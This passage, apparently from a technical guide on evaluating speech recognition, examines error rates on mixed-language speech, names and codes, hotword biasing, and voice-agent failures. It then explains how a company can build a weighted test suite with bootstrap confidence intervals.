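Real mixed speech is scarce, so developers often create artificial examples. For the *Fun-ASR Technical Report*, Alibaba collected more than 40,000 English keywords and phrases from fields such as technology and finance. It then used a language model to write Chinese–English sentences containing them, and a speech synthesiser to read the sentences in various voices.

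Alibaba tested the result on a public set, which also uses synthetic voices, and on its own recordings. The table gives error rates for whole recordings and for live transcription, where the system writes as the person speaks.

| Test | Without artificial data (%) | With artificial data (%) | After the final training stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set, whole recordings | 4.53 | 1.70 | 1.59 |
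| Alibaba's recordings, whole recordings | 4.76 | 4.56 | 4.50 |
| Public set, live | 6.19 | 5.85 | 2.28 |
| Alibaba's recordings, live | 6.32 | 5.68 | 5.07 |

With whole recordings, the two sets were about equally hard at first. The synthetic data then removed 62% of the errors on the public set but only 4% on Alibaba's recordings. The gains probably differed because the model had learned to transcribe synthetic speech, which helped much less with real people.

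The live results complicate this explanation because the large difference appeared only after the final training stage. The artificial data removed 5% of the errors on the public set and 10% on Alibaba's recordings. Alibaba does not give the size of either set, so these smaller changes may be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested the value of synthetic speech more directly. They trained the same small model once on real Mandarin–English conversations and once on synthetic speech made from the same transcripts. On real conversations, the model had an MER of 18.9% when trained on real speech and 37.9% when trained on synthetic speech. Both training sets contained the same words, so the difference must come from how the speech sounded. Some of it may reflect recording conditions, because the real training speech came from the same collection as the test.

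### The same systems in one language and in two

WildASR, the benchmark from Boson AI, includes 700 clips each of Chinese, Japanese and Korean mixed with English. People recorded the clips from machine-written sentences. The table compares the seven systems' MER on these clips with their CER on FLEURS, where each sentence is in one language.

| System | Chinese (%) | Chinese–English (%) | Japanese (%) | Japanese–English (%) | Korean (%) | Korean–English (%) |
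|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 6.4 | 21.9 | 3.0 | 24.4 | 4.0 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7 | 20.7 | 2.7 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 18.2 |
| Whisper large v3 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 29.6 |
| Scribe V1 | 8.7 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 22.8 | 5.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 9.1 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 80.5 | 12.7 | 211.7 |
| Nova 2 | 10.1 | 33.7 | 7.0 | 32.0 | 6.5 | 56.4 |

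Every system does worse on mixed speech in all three languages. The median increase in error is 1.6-fold in Chinese, about fivefold in Japanese and sixfold in Korean. The ranking of systems also changes. In Chinese, GPT-4o Transcribe falls from second to sixth, and Scribe V1 rises from fifth to second.

Tay and colleagues gave the models a standard instruction that asked for a transcript in one named language. This may have made the mixed clips harder, because it could lead a model to translate the English words or write them in the wrong script.

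A separate Korean–English test gives similar results. For *HiKE*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 13 bilingual people read 1,121 scripted utterances, 2.2 hours in all. GPT-4o Transcribe had an MER of 23.3% on these recordings, compared with 2.5% on Korean FLEURS and 3.3% on English FLEURS. The largest Whisper model had 25.8%, compared with 3.2% and 4.4%. Whisper did better when the language changed between sentences (12.3%) than when a single word changed (30.6%). GPT-4o Transcribe showed the opposite pattern, but only 57 of the utterances switch between sentences.

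Paik and colleagues then trained a medium-sized Whisper model on real mixed speech. Its MER on their test fell from 37.3% to 10.0%, but its error rate on the Korean part of FLEURS, a public benchmark, rose from 3.4% to 6.0%. A developer who checked only FLEURS would have rejected the model, even though it was far better for bilingual users.

### Unscripted conversations

CS-Dialogue contains 104 hours of conversation between 200 Mandarin speakers who are fluent in English. They chose their own words, but a timekeeper prompted them to start in Mandarin, then mix the languages, and finish in English. The test set has 16.7 hours from 30 people, and only 28% of it is mixed utterances. The table shows the results for six models.

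| Model | Chinese, CER (%) | English, WER (%) | Both, MER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseVoice-Small | 4.4 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| Paraformer | 3.7 | 32.0 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.2 | 19.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 4.8 | 36.1 | 11.7 |
| Whisper large v2 | 10.7 | 31.1 | 15.3 |
| Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime | 17.4 | 39.2 | 22.2 |

Paraformer and Qwen2-Audio have almost the same MER, although Paraformer gets far more of the English wrong. The combined figure does not show that a company whose customers use English for product names would be better off with Qwen2-Audio.

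AfriSwitch contains 61 hours of speech from YouTube and podcasts, where speakers switched languages without being asked to. It covers 16 African languages and language varieties, mostly mixed with English. Ashungafac and colleagues tested five systems on 12 of these languages and varieties. Sahara V2.5 had the lowest average WER, 35.9%, followed by Omnilingual with 51.5%, Gemini 3.6 with 55.1% and ElevenLabs' recogniser with 56.5%. All three researchers work at Intron Health, which makes Sahara.

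They say these rates are far higher than published ones for the same languages spoken alone. But they did not test the systems on single-language recordings, and they counted missing tone marks as errors, which many published results do not.

### How much of the difficulty comes from mixing

Mixed speech usually differs from benchmark speech in other ways. It tends to be spontaneous, and many speakers have an accent in at least one of the languages. The recogniser may also be weak in one of the languages. How well systems handle the language seems to matter more than how often people switch. In AfriSwitch, Swahili speakers switch most often, about ten times per clip, yet the five systems' average WER is only 38.4%, compared with 81.2% for Luganda speakers, who switch four times per clip.

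The results from Abdoli and colleagues have a similar problem. They asked people to perform 1,200 mixed utterances and sorted them into four groups by difficulty. Google's Chirp 3 had a WER of 4.4% on the easiest group and 61.5% on the hardest. But the difficulty score depends heavily on changes of script, which do not occur between German and English, so the easiest group is probably almost all German. The other three groups must then be Arabic and Persian, and GPT-4o Transcribe had similar WERs on the easiest of these (46.2%) and the hardest (45.2%).

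Comparing words within the same recording removes many of these differences. On 1,041 mixed utterances from CS-Dialogue, Zhou and colleagues found that Paraformer got 21.2% of the units next to a switch wrong, compared with 4.2% of the others. The two groups had the same speakers, microphones and topics, but they still differed in language, because every switch has an English word on one side, while most of the other units are Chinese.

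English words probably make up between a third and a half of the units next to a switch. At Paraformer's overall error rates of 32.0% for English and 3.7% for Chinese, the units next to a switch would have an error rate of roughly 13% to 18% even if switching did no harm. Switching itself would then add only about 3 to 8 points. The effect could be larger, since the 32.0% already includes English words next to switches.

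Gupta and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of mixing. They compared 1,212 mixed requests with versions of the same requests in one language, all in synthetic voices. Mixing added about 2 to 5 points to the WER of AssemblyAI's Universal-3.5 Pro, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and Gemini 3 Flash. For Voxtral and Parakeet, it added 7 to 10 points on the harder language pairs. Part of this increase may have come from telling the systems which language to expect in the single-language versions but not in the mixed ones.

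Synthetic voices also leave out the hesitations and accents of real bilingual speakers, so mixing languages may raise error rates more in real use than in these tests. ElevenLabs made both the voices and Scribe v2, which had the lowest WER on all the European language pairs and may have benefited from familiar-sounding speech. A fairer comparison would use recordings of the same people speaking each language alone and then mixing the two. CS-Dialogue already contains such recordings for Mandarin and English.

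## Names, numbers and technical vocabulary

Bilingual speakers often switch languages for a product name or technical term, but such words are also hard to recognise when the speaker uses only one language. A recogniser can transcribe nearly all of a call correctly and still get the caller's surname or order number wrong.

A new drug's name may appear in a model's training recordings only a few times or not at all. The sound alone often fits several spellings. In one recording described in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report*, Alibaba's model wrote the Chinese name 张贵生 as 张桂生, which sounds exactly the same. When the sound is ambiguous, the decoder tends to choose the more common word, which can be dangerous. *PROFASR-BENCH* (Piskala, 2025) gives the example of a system that wrote "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, for "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure.

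### Measuring errors on key terms

Errors in key terms have little effect on WER because these terms are a small share of all words. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 words are key terms and a system gets half of them wrong. Those ten errors add one percentage point to the WER, or slightly more if the system breaks some terms into several words. Two systems with WERs of 5% and 6% look similar, although one may get every key term right and the other only half.

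*How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) reports almost exactly this pattern in 48 hours of English YouTube speech. It counts a word as rare if it occurs at least four times in the collection but in only one video. Whisper large v2 got 48% of the rare words wrong and 5% of the others. Its overall WER was 5.8%, which implies that rare words made up about 2% of all words.

To measure such errors directly, researchers use recall and precision:

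recall = key terms transcribed correctly / key terms spoken

precision = key terms transcribed correctly / key terms in the output

Suppose callers say 20 names from a list. The system transcribes 18 of them correctly but also writes six listed names that nobody said. Its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its precision is 18/24, or 75%. The F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 82%. Recall alone would favour a system that writes a listed name whenever something sounds vaguely similar.

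Account numbers and email addresses need a stricter measure, because one wrong character makes them useless. Researchers use the exact-match rate, which is the share of these values transcribed without any errors.

### Voice Code Bench

The company Besimple AI built Voice Code Bench to measure exact matches. It invented 1,482 values of 26 types, wrote workplace scripts containing them, and had people record the scripts in 300 clips totaling 5.6 hours.

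Whisper large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both have a WER of about 10% on these clips, but Zhong and Bezzam report that Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. Whisper therefore lost about 188 values and Parakeet about 314.

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, does the scoring. It accepts a value in any form that a reader could work back to the original, such as a command-line option spelled out in words. In the benchmark's own check, the judge agreed with a human reviewer on all 200 decisions, though that check may have used a different model.

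Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) gives results for 17 systems, tested in August without any hints about the values. The table shows seven of them.

| System | WER (%) | Values preserved (%) | Clips with every value preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 4.0 | 88.7 | 59.7 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 5.5 | 77.1 | 30.3 |
| Whisper large v3 | 5.8 | 87.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT Live Transcribe | 5.9 | 91.4 | 67.7 |
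| Cohere Transcribe | 7.0 | 83.9 | 44.7 |
| Cartesia Ink 2 | 9.2 | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 9.5 | 88.0 | 59.3 |

Whisper's word error rate is lower in Vals AI's test than in Hugging Face's, probably because Vals AI accepts both the spoken and the written form of a value.

AssemblyAI's system ties for fourth place by WER but comes last on values, while Cartesia's is 14th by WER and second on values. Across the 17 systems, the rank correlation between the two measures is only about 0.07. Ten systems are within about two points of each other on values, so their exact order means little, but the 14-point gap between first and last would matter to anyone who takes orders by phone.

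On average, the systems preserved 98% to 99% of dates, plain numbers and percentages, but only 62% of email addresses, 52% of file paths and 46% of web addresses. In one clip, GPT-4o wrote "lakeroot" for "lakeroute" in a web address and "KHR" for "K8R" in a serial number. AssemblyAI's system preserved 67% of reference numbers, compared with 94% for GPT Live Transcribe.

Even the best system got every value right in only two thirds of the clips, because each clip contains about five values. It would be right more often on calls with a single account number.

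### Medicine, finance and law

*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) scores transcripts of medical speech using a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. It removes all other words from both the reference and the output, then calculates the WER of what remains. A term of several words counts as one unit, so transcribing "insulin glargine" as "insulin lispro" is a complete error.

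Behling tested small models on two public sets. One contains the doctors' side of 57 mock consultations, where 2.7% of the words are medical terms. The other has 543 utterances of accented English with many drug names, and 11.6% of its words are medical terms.

| System | Consultations, all words (%) | Consultations, medical terms (%) | Drug-rich speech, all words (%) | Drug-rich speech, medical terms (%) |
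|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 19.1 | 23.4 | 23.0 | 30.8 |
| Moonshine base | 20.2 | 25.2 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| MedASR | 42.8 | 24.5 | 17.9 | 18.6 |

MedASR, which was trained on doctors' dictation, makes more than twice as many errors as the others on the consultations. Yet it recognises the medical terms in them about as well as the others do, given 95% intervals of almost three points on each side. A clinic might still consider MedASR for extracting only drugs and diagnoses, but could not use it to produce a readable record.

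The fixed list makes the test easy to repeat, but it covered only 20% of the medical words that human annotators marked in the drug-rich set, partly because it lacks many Indian brand names.

*Contextual Earnings-22* (Durmus, Cen and colleagues, 2026) uses 760 clips of 15 seconds from 55 companies' earnings calls. Every clip contains the name of a person, company or product. Human reviewers corrected words in 29.5% of the clips, often because the original transcript had a misspelled name or just "inaudible". The researchers work at Argmax, which sells speech recognition software with a custom-vocabulary feature.

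They suggest that such vocabulary is the main difference between academic and industrial tests. It may be the main difference in how useful the transcripts are, but it is unlikely to be the main difference in WER. In Behling's consultations, medical terms account for only about 0.6 points of Whisper's 19.1% WER (2.7% of the words times an error rate of 23.4%). Even in the speech with many drug names, they account for about 3.6 of 23.0 points.

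Piskala's benchmark covers technology, law, finance and medicine. A language model wrote sentences full of professional terms, and a speech synthesiser read them in four voices. Whisper small had a WER of 2.3% on technology, 8.5% on law, 13.3% on finance and 15.8% on medicine. These figures roughly indicate which vocabulary is hard to recognise, but they may partly reflect how well the synthesiser pronounced drug names. The low figure for technology contrasts with the results for commands and file paths in Voice Code Bench.

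### Alibaba's tests of industry terms

Alibaba tested its Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR on private recordings from 15 fields, including healthcare, agriculture and manufacturing, and measured recall of specialised terms. The model had higher recall than ByteDance's Doubao-ASR and a Tencent system in all 15 fields. Its lead was especially large in software and IT, where programming library names appear and change quickly.

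Alibaba had prepared the model for this kind of test with artificial training data, similar to its data for mixed Chinese and English but built around terms from fields such as finance, healthcare and IT. If the test contains some of the same terms, the gains may not extend to a customer's own product names. Alibaba also does not report precision, so the results do not show how often the model wrote a specialised term that nobody had said.

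In a second private test, systems with good public scores missed many people's names. Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR recognised 62% of the names, Alibaba's Fun-ASR-Flash 37% and Doubao-ASR 32%. All three have character error rates below 1.6% on AISHELL-1, a public set of read Mandarin.

### How hotwords work

Customers often know in advance which names will come up, and many systems let them supply these as hotwords. Alibaba's Fun-ASR uses them as follows, according to the *Fun-ASR Technical Report*:

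1. Before any recording arrives, the system converts each Chinese hotword into a sequence of speech sounds. For other languages it uses pieces of words instead.
2. A fast, simple decoder makes a first guess at the whole utterance.
3. The system searches the list for hotwords that resemble some part of that guess. It measures the resemblance by edit distance, the number of sounds it would have to change, add or remove to turn one into the other.
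4. The main decoder receives the audio, the first guess and the hotwords found in the search, and writes the final text.

Suppose a customer's list contains 张贵生 and the first guess is 张桂生. The two names sound the same, so the edit distance between their pronunciations is zero and the search finds the listed name. The main decoder can then output the customer's spelling. A search by written characters would have found only a partial match.

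With hotwords, Fun-ASR's recall of people's names rose from 75% to 100%. In the other nine topics tested, which include chemistry, religion and food, recall was between 97% and 100%. Alibaba doesn't report recall without hotwords for these nine, so it is unclear how much the hotwords helped there.

In the second private test of Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR, Alibaba measured recall with and without hotwords for three systems. The new model gives high-priority hotwords more weight than other hotwords.

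| Terms | Doubao-ASR, without (%) | Doubao-ASR, with (%) | Fun-ASR-Flash, without (%) | Fun-ASR-Flash, with (%) | Qwen-Audio, without (%) | Qwen-Audio, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's names, high priority | 32.3 | 82.6 | 37.3 | 95.3 | 62.1 | 99.4 |
| Product names, high priority | 67.6 | 78.7 | 73.6 | 89.9 | 72.9 | 99.1 |
| Subject terms, high priority | 75.1 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 92.5 | 69.4 | 99.4 |
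| Subject terms, lower priority | 84.4 | 93.0 | 86.0 | 96.7 | 88.5 | 95.3 |
| Buzzwords, lower priority | 51.2 | 89.5 | 53.9 | 87.0 | 74.0 | 88.3 |

A test without the customer's hotword list can understate a system's performance and even reverse how systems rank. On high-priority subject terms, for example, Qwen-Audio has the lowest recall without hotwords and the highest with them.

The near-perfect figures for high-priority terms may overstate the system's accuracy in real use. During training, a language model assigned the priorities by comparing the hotwords with the reference transcripts. If Alibaba did the same for the test, the system received information that no customer could supply. Qwen-Audio loses first place on the two sets of lower-priority terms when every system is given the hotword list.

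### False insertions and unrealistic lists

Listing a term as a hotword makes it more likely to appear in the output, whether or not anyone said it. When Alibaba trained Fun-ASR, it found that rewarding recall alone tended to increase insertions, so it also rewarded keyword accuracy. Alibaba does not report how many false insertions remained.

Durmus and colleagues give examples of errors from earnings calls. Given a list of names, Argmax's own system transcribed "Good morning Johan" as "Good morning Julien", another name on the list. An open version of Whisper wrote the company name "Sify" over and over, and OpenAI's commercial service translated an English question into Swedish.

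Most systems in the test did better with a list of only the names in the clip than with a list of all the names in the hour-long call. The longer list mainly reduced precision. Even the longer list was more complete than a real customer's would be, because the researchers extracted it from the call's transcript. Argmax advertises an increase in its F-score from 64% to 92% with a custom vocabulary, but a customer with a less complete list should expect a smaller gain.

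Huber and Waibel measured the effect of irrelevant entries in the word list. They first gave each system only the rare words in the current utterance, then added 250 rare words from elsewhere in the test. They had trained an extension for the Whisper system that treats each listed word as a new entry in the decoder's vocabulary. The other systems received the list as part of a text prompt. The table shows error rates on the rare words.

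| System | YouTube, no list (%) | YouTube, exact list (%) | YouTube, 250 extra words (%) | Earnings calls, no list (%) | Earnings calls, exact list (%) | Earnings calls, 250 extra words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large v2, extended | 48.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 18.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 56.8 | 24.5 | 48.3 | 21.6 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 51.6 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 30.8 | 13.1 | 18.4 |
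| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2 | 4.2 | 27.9 | 24.6 | 9.4 | 16.4 |

VibeVoice-ASR looks like the best choice on both sets when the word list is drawn from the reference answers, but with 250 extra words in the list, it makes four times as many errors on YouTube's rare words as the extended Whisper. The extension had an advantage in this test because Huber and Waibel trained it with lists of about 200 words that were mostly irrelevant.

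The extension still inserted some listed words that nobody had said. On LibriSpeech clean, the extra words raised its error rate on ordinary words from 2.6% to 3.0%, and most of the additional errors were insertions. This increase is small compared with the removal of about 80% of the errors on rare words, but a company whose recordings seldom contain listed names would get the additional errors with little benefit.

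One remedy is to shorten the list for each recording. Huber and Waibel had Qwen3-Omni check every listed word against the audio and discard those it did not detect. With 250 extra words on the list, this filtering reduced VibeVoice-ASR's error rate on rare words in the earnings calls from 16.4% to 12.1%. However, it requires a separate query to a large model for every listed word.

*Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster search tested at Alibaba. One network turns the recording into a vector, another does the same for each of 98,000 medical and media terms, and the system gives the speech recognizer the terms whose vectors are most similar to the recording's. The test set contained 240 media and 240 medical utterances, mostly ones that had caused errors before.

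On the media utterances, the right term was among the candidates 83% of the time with one candidate and 94% with ten. But the share of key terms missing from the transcript fell from 22.6% without hotwords to 12.0% with two candidates, then rose to 15.2% with ten, because the extra candidates interfered with recognition more than they helped. After further training that rewarded ignoring irrelevant terms, the system missed 8.3% with two candidates. Accuracy on about 5,000 ordinary utterances hardly changed, so a well-trained system can use a large vocabulary without becoming much less accurate on other speech.

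Some systems accept a prompt but make little use of it. In Piskala's tests, giving Whisper models and Qwen2.5-Omni a description of the speaker or subject barely changed their average WER. Even a prompt containing the correct transcript made little difference. These models were small, however, and the newer models that Huber and Waibel tested clearly used the lists they were given. A buyer therefore needs to test whether a system makes use of its prompt.

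### Which errors make voice agents fail

A human reader can often guess what a garbled sentence meant, but a program that acts on the transcript may do the wrong thing. Salesforce, which built a test of spoken requests to such programs, points out that "final_report.pdf" and "final report.pdf" are different files.

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) studied this problem in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, using 594 spoken requests, half of them from Salesforce's test. A recogniser transcribed each request, and a language model, Qwen2.5 7B, chose which software tool to use and with what values. Given the correct transcripts, the model chose the right action for 82.3% of the requests. This fell to 74.9% with transcripts from Whisper large v3 (6.3% WER) and 71.9% with those from Paraformer (8.1% WER). A third recogniser came between them on both measures, so ranking the three by WER gave the same order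 as ranking them by correct actions.

To find out which errors led to wrong actions, Wang and colleagues made one edit at a time to the correct transcripts of 210 of the requests. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, they could change "the" to "a" or "22" to "32". The table shows how much each kind of edit lowered the share of correct actions.

| Edited word | Fall in correct actions (points) | 95% interval |
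|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 | 20.0 to 31.9 |
| Number, date or identifier | 21.9 | 16.7 to 27.6 |
| Name | 17.1 | 12.4 to 22.4 |
| Word that identifies the task | 12.4 | 8.1 to 17.1 |
| Other value the tool needs | 9.5 | 5.7 to 13.8 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 0.5 to 5.7 |
| Other word | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.8 |

A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the same order, with slightly smaller losses for most kinds of edit. Nearly half of the failures in the main experiment were calls to the right tool with a wrong value. These errors are hard to notice because the program runs normally.

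The loss for numbers is surprisingly small. If the transcript has 32 where the user said 22, the agent cannot tell, so nearly every such edit should cause a failure. Probably many of the edits were milder than this example, or the rest of the request made the right value clear. The figures are therefore better for comparing kinds of error than for predicting how often an agent will fail. The speech was also synthetic, and larger language models might recover from more of the errors.

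The recognisers' own mistakes had a similar pattern. The agent failed in 20 of 42 cases where the recogniser got a negation wrong, 35 of 104 with a wrong number and 19 of 201 with a wrong function word. Some of these transcripts contained several errors, so the word in question was not always the cause. Still, the result for negations suggests that tests that count only names and technical terms miss important errors. "Not" is so common that it would never appear on a customer's hotword list, but leaving it out can reverse an instruction.

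## Building a test suite that predicts performance in use

No public ranking measures how often a recogniser drops "not" from a customer's instruction, or how well it recognises one company's product names over that company's phone lines. A company that needs this information has to build its own test. Most of the work is choosing and transcribing the recordings.

### Start with the decision

A test is worth running only if the result could change what the company does, so the company should first write down the decision the test will inform. If it is considering a system that costs twice as much as its present one, it needs to know the difference between the two systems' error rates on its own calls, and it can decide in advance how large a difference would justify the price. If it wants software to change bookings without a person checking, it needs to know how often a system gets a booking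 number wrong, and an average WER is of little help.

A few hours of calls can be enough to show that one system is better than another, but showing that a serious error is rare can take much more. If a system transcribes 100 booking numbers without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 numbers without a mistake.

The company should also fix the recordings and the scoring rules before it sees any output, as Ayllon and colleagues did for Hume AI's benchmark. Otherwise it may be tempted to drop a recording as unfair because a favoured system did badly on it.

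### Sample real speech and weight it

The most direct way to make a test resemble the speech in use is to sample that speech at random. Wright, Liberman and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), using the world's largest online collection of poetry readings and discussions. They sampled nearly 10 hours, had trained annotators transcribe them, and compared eight systems. Rev.ai had the lowest WER, and Whisper was the best open system as long as it did not hallucinate. The differences were so small that other considerations could reasonably decide which system to use.

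A company needs its customers' consent to use their calls, and the calls of those who agree can differ from the rest. People calling about a debt may refuse more often than people calling about a delivery. The company can compare the length and subject of the calls it has consent to use with those of all its calls, and give more weight to any kind that is underrepresented.

Cutting names and account numbers from recordings to protect privacy would remove some of the words that matter most. Keeping the original recordings and restricting who can listen to them is better. Where that is impossible, volunteers can record invented values, as they did for Voice Code Bench. Besimple AI, which built that benchmark, notes that this exposes less real data, but that invented values may differ from real ones in frequency and context.

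The next step is to label each recording by condition, such as phone line type, noise level, the speaker's accent and the subject of the call. Measurements of the sound make better labels than the type of place, since speech recorded in an office can be harder to recognise than speech recorded on a street. A few conditions are enough, because each extra one splits the recordings into smaller groups.

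A purely random sample contains very few recordings of any rare condition, so the company can include extra ones and then weight each condition's WER by its share of the words spoken in actual use.

Suppose speakerphone calls make up 3% of the words a company's customers say. In a random sample of 13,500 words, only about 405 would come from speakerphones, less than three minutes of speech. The company instead takes 4,500 words from each of three conditions:

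| Condition | Share of words in use | Words in the test | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet line | 85% | 4,500 | 6 |
| Background noise | 12% | 4,500 | 17 |
| Speakerphone | 3% | 4,500 | 28 |

The weighted result is 0.85 × 6 + 0.12 × 17 + 0.03 × 28 = 8.0%. An unweighted average would be 17%, more than twice the error rate customers would see. To find the shares, the company can label a larger random sample without transcribing it, and use any recogniser's output to estimate the number of words.

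Within each condition, recordings still have to be chosen at random. Engineers often save the calls on which their current system failed, and these are useful for finding faults. But a test made from them is biased against the current system in a way that no weighting can correct, because the calls were selected for that system's errors and not for those of its competitors.

### Write the rules, then choose the measures

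Before they start, transcribers need written rules for hesitations, repeated words, numbers, unclear speech and people talking at once. Without them, each transcriber makes up their own. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2025) met a large-scale version of this problem when they combined existing collections for *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge*, a multilingual speech recognition competition. The Serbian transcripts in FLEURS used the Latin alphabet, while those in Common Voice used Cyrillic. The team dropped Norwegian, partly because it was unclear which of its two written standards some sources followed.

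Two people should transcribe part of the test independently. Where they disagree, either the transcription rules or the speech is unclear, and the company can fix the rules before paying for the rest. Neither person should start from a draft by one of the systems in the test, because any mistakes they overlook will count in that system's favour. For languages with variable spelling, the reference also needs accepted alternatives, like those Bhogale and colleagues used for Indian languages.

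The choice of measures depends on what errors cost. Suppose a call centre handles 10,000 calls a day, each with 600 words and one account number:

| System | WER | Calls with a wrong account number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 12% |
| B | 7% | 5% |

If the software uses the number to find the customer's account, and each failure takes a member of staff two minutes to handle, system B prevents 700 failures and saves about 23 hours of work a day. That makes it the better choice if nobody corrects the transcripts. If staff also correct every transcript by hand, system B's extra errors add 60,000 corrections a day. At two seconds each, these take about 33 hours, more than system B saves, so system A is the better choice.

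### Run each system as customers will use it

Settings can change an error rate as much as the choice of system does. If the product shows text while people are still talking, the test has to use live transcription, which is often less accurate, as it was for Alibaba's Fun-ASR on mixed Chinese and English.

Live transcription also has to be quick. According to *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), the usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, the processing time divided by the length of the audio. But a low factor does not guarantee a short wait. A system that collects ten seconds of speech and then transcribes it in one second has a factor of 0.1, yet the first words appear eleven seconds after the speaker began. A company that needs live captions should measure the delay between speech and captions directly.

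Long calls should go through the same segmenter the product uses. Hotwords should come from the list the company would supply, such as its customer records on the day of the call, not from the test's reference transcripts.

Besimple AI recommends saving outputs with their dates and version numbers, because providers can change a commercial system without changing its name. It also advises reporting results with and without prompts, word lists or later corrections, to show the effect of each. Updates to scoring software can also change results, so Zhong and Bezzam use a fixed version of the language model that judges Voice Code Bench.

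### How precise the result is

Suppose the test contains 1.5 hours of speech, or about 13,500 words, and a system has a WER of 8%. If an error on one word were unrelated to errors on the others, the standard error would be:

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 13,500) = 0.0023, or 0.23 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about ±0.46 points. This is too narrow, because errors cluster by speaker. A system that struggles with one caller's accent or bad line will get many of that caller's words wrong, so the caller's hundredth word adds little information to the first 99.

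If clustering reduces the information fivefold, the 13,500 words are equivalent to 2,700 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √5, to about ±1 percentage point, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 9%.

The fivefold loss is an assumption, but Liu and Peng (2019) give some support for it in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*. They compared two versions of a Facebook recogniser on the AMI meeting recordings. The standard error of the difference was 0.067 points when they treated every utterance as independent and 0.153 points when they grouped utterances by speaker and meeting, so grouping made the variance about five times as large. On another set of conversations, the increase was 2.5 times. The baseline for these ratios is independent utterances rather than independent words, so they are only a rough guide.

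The loss depends on how many people are in the test. A standard approximation is:

loss of information = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of words per speaker and ρ is the correlation between errors on two words from the same speaker. A fivefold loss with 30 speakers implies a ρ of about 0.009. The table uses that value for the same 13,500 words divided among different numbers of speakers.

| Speakers | Words from each | Loss of information | 95% margin (points) |
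|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,350 | 13-fold | ±1.7 |
| 30 | 450 | 5-fold | ±1.0 |
| 90 | 150 | 2.3-fold | ±0.7 |

One minute of audio from each of 90 customers is much more informative than nine minutes from each of ten, and costs about the same to transcribe.

Oversampling also affects precision. The next table uses the three conditions from the earlier example and assumes a fivefold loss in each.

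| Words from quiet lines, noise and speakerphones | Overall margin (points) | Margin for noise (points) | Margin for speakerphones (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,475, 1,620 and 405, as in use | ±1.0 | ±4.1 | ±9.8 |
| 9,000, 2,500 and 2,000 | ±1.0 | ±3.3 | ±4.4 |
| 4,500 of each | ±1.4 | ±2.5 | ±2.9 |

Moderate oversampling more than halves the uncertainty about speakerphones and hardly affects the overall result. Equal-sized groups make sense only if the company cares about each condition for its own sake.

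### Resample speakers and compare systems on the same recordings

These formulas require a guess about clustering. A better method, which Liu and Peng call the blockwise bootstrap, estimates the uncertainty from the test results themselves:

1. For each speaker, count the words in the reference and the errors made by each system.
2. Draw as many speakers as the test contains, at random, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
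3. Calculate both systems' WER for the drawn speakers and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

In a weighted test, the company draws speakers separately within each condition and then applies the weights. When people talk to each other, drawing whole conversations rather than individual speakers is safer, because a bad line or an unusual subject affects everyone in the call. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference.

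Confidence intervals for the difference between two systems are too narrow if they are computed by resampling single utterances rather than whole groups of related ones. Liu and Peng simulated a test of 3,000 utterances in which one system was truly better by 0.5 points and errors were correlated within groups of 30 utterances. With a correlation of 0.2, the 95% intervals from resampling single utterances contained the true difference only 54% of the time. Resampling whole groups raised this to 95%. On the AMI recordings, where the new Facebook system was better by 1.80 points, resampling whole groups widened the interval from 1.67–1.94 to 1.51–2.09. The wider interval still excludes zero, but an interval of that width around a lead of 0.2 points would not.

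Some companies do not know which recordings come from the same person. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes a way to estimate which utterances belong together and then resample the estimated groups.

Testing both systems on the same recordings removes much of the remaining uncertainty. Suppose each system's WER has a margin of ±1 point. If the company tested them on different callers, the margin for the difference would be about ±1.4 points, and one system could win because it got the easier callers. On the same recordings, a difficult caller usually raises both error rates, so most of the effect cancels out of the difference. If the two systems' results have a 0.8 correlation, the margin for the difference falls to about ±0.6 points. With the same 1.5 hours of recordings, the company could then confirm a one-point lead that separate samples would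 leave in doubt.

Even a well-designed comparison provides little information about small groups of speakers. Besimple AI considers the 85 speakers in its benchmark too few to compare systems by speakers' backgrounds.

### Check the prediction against later results

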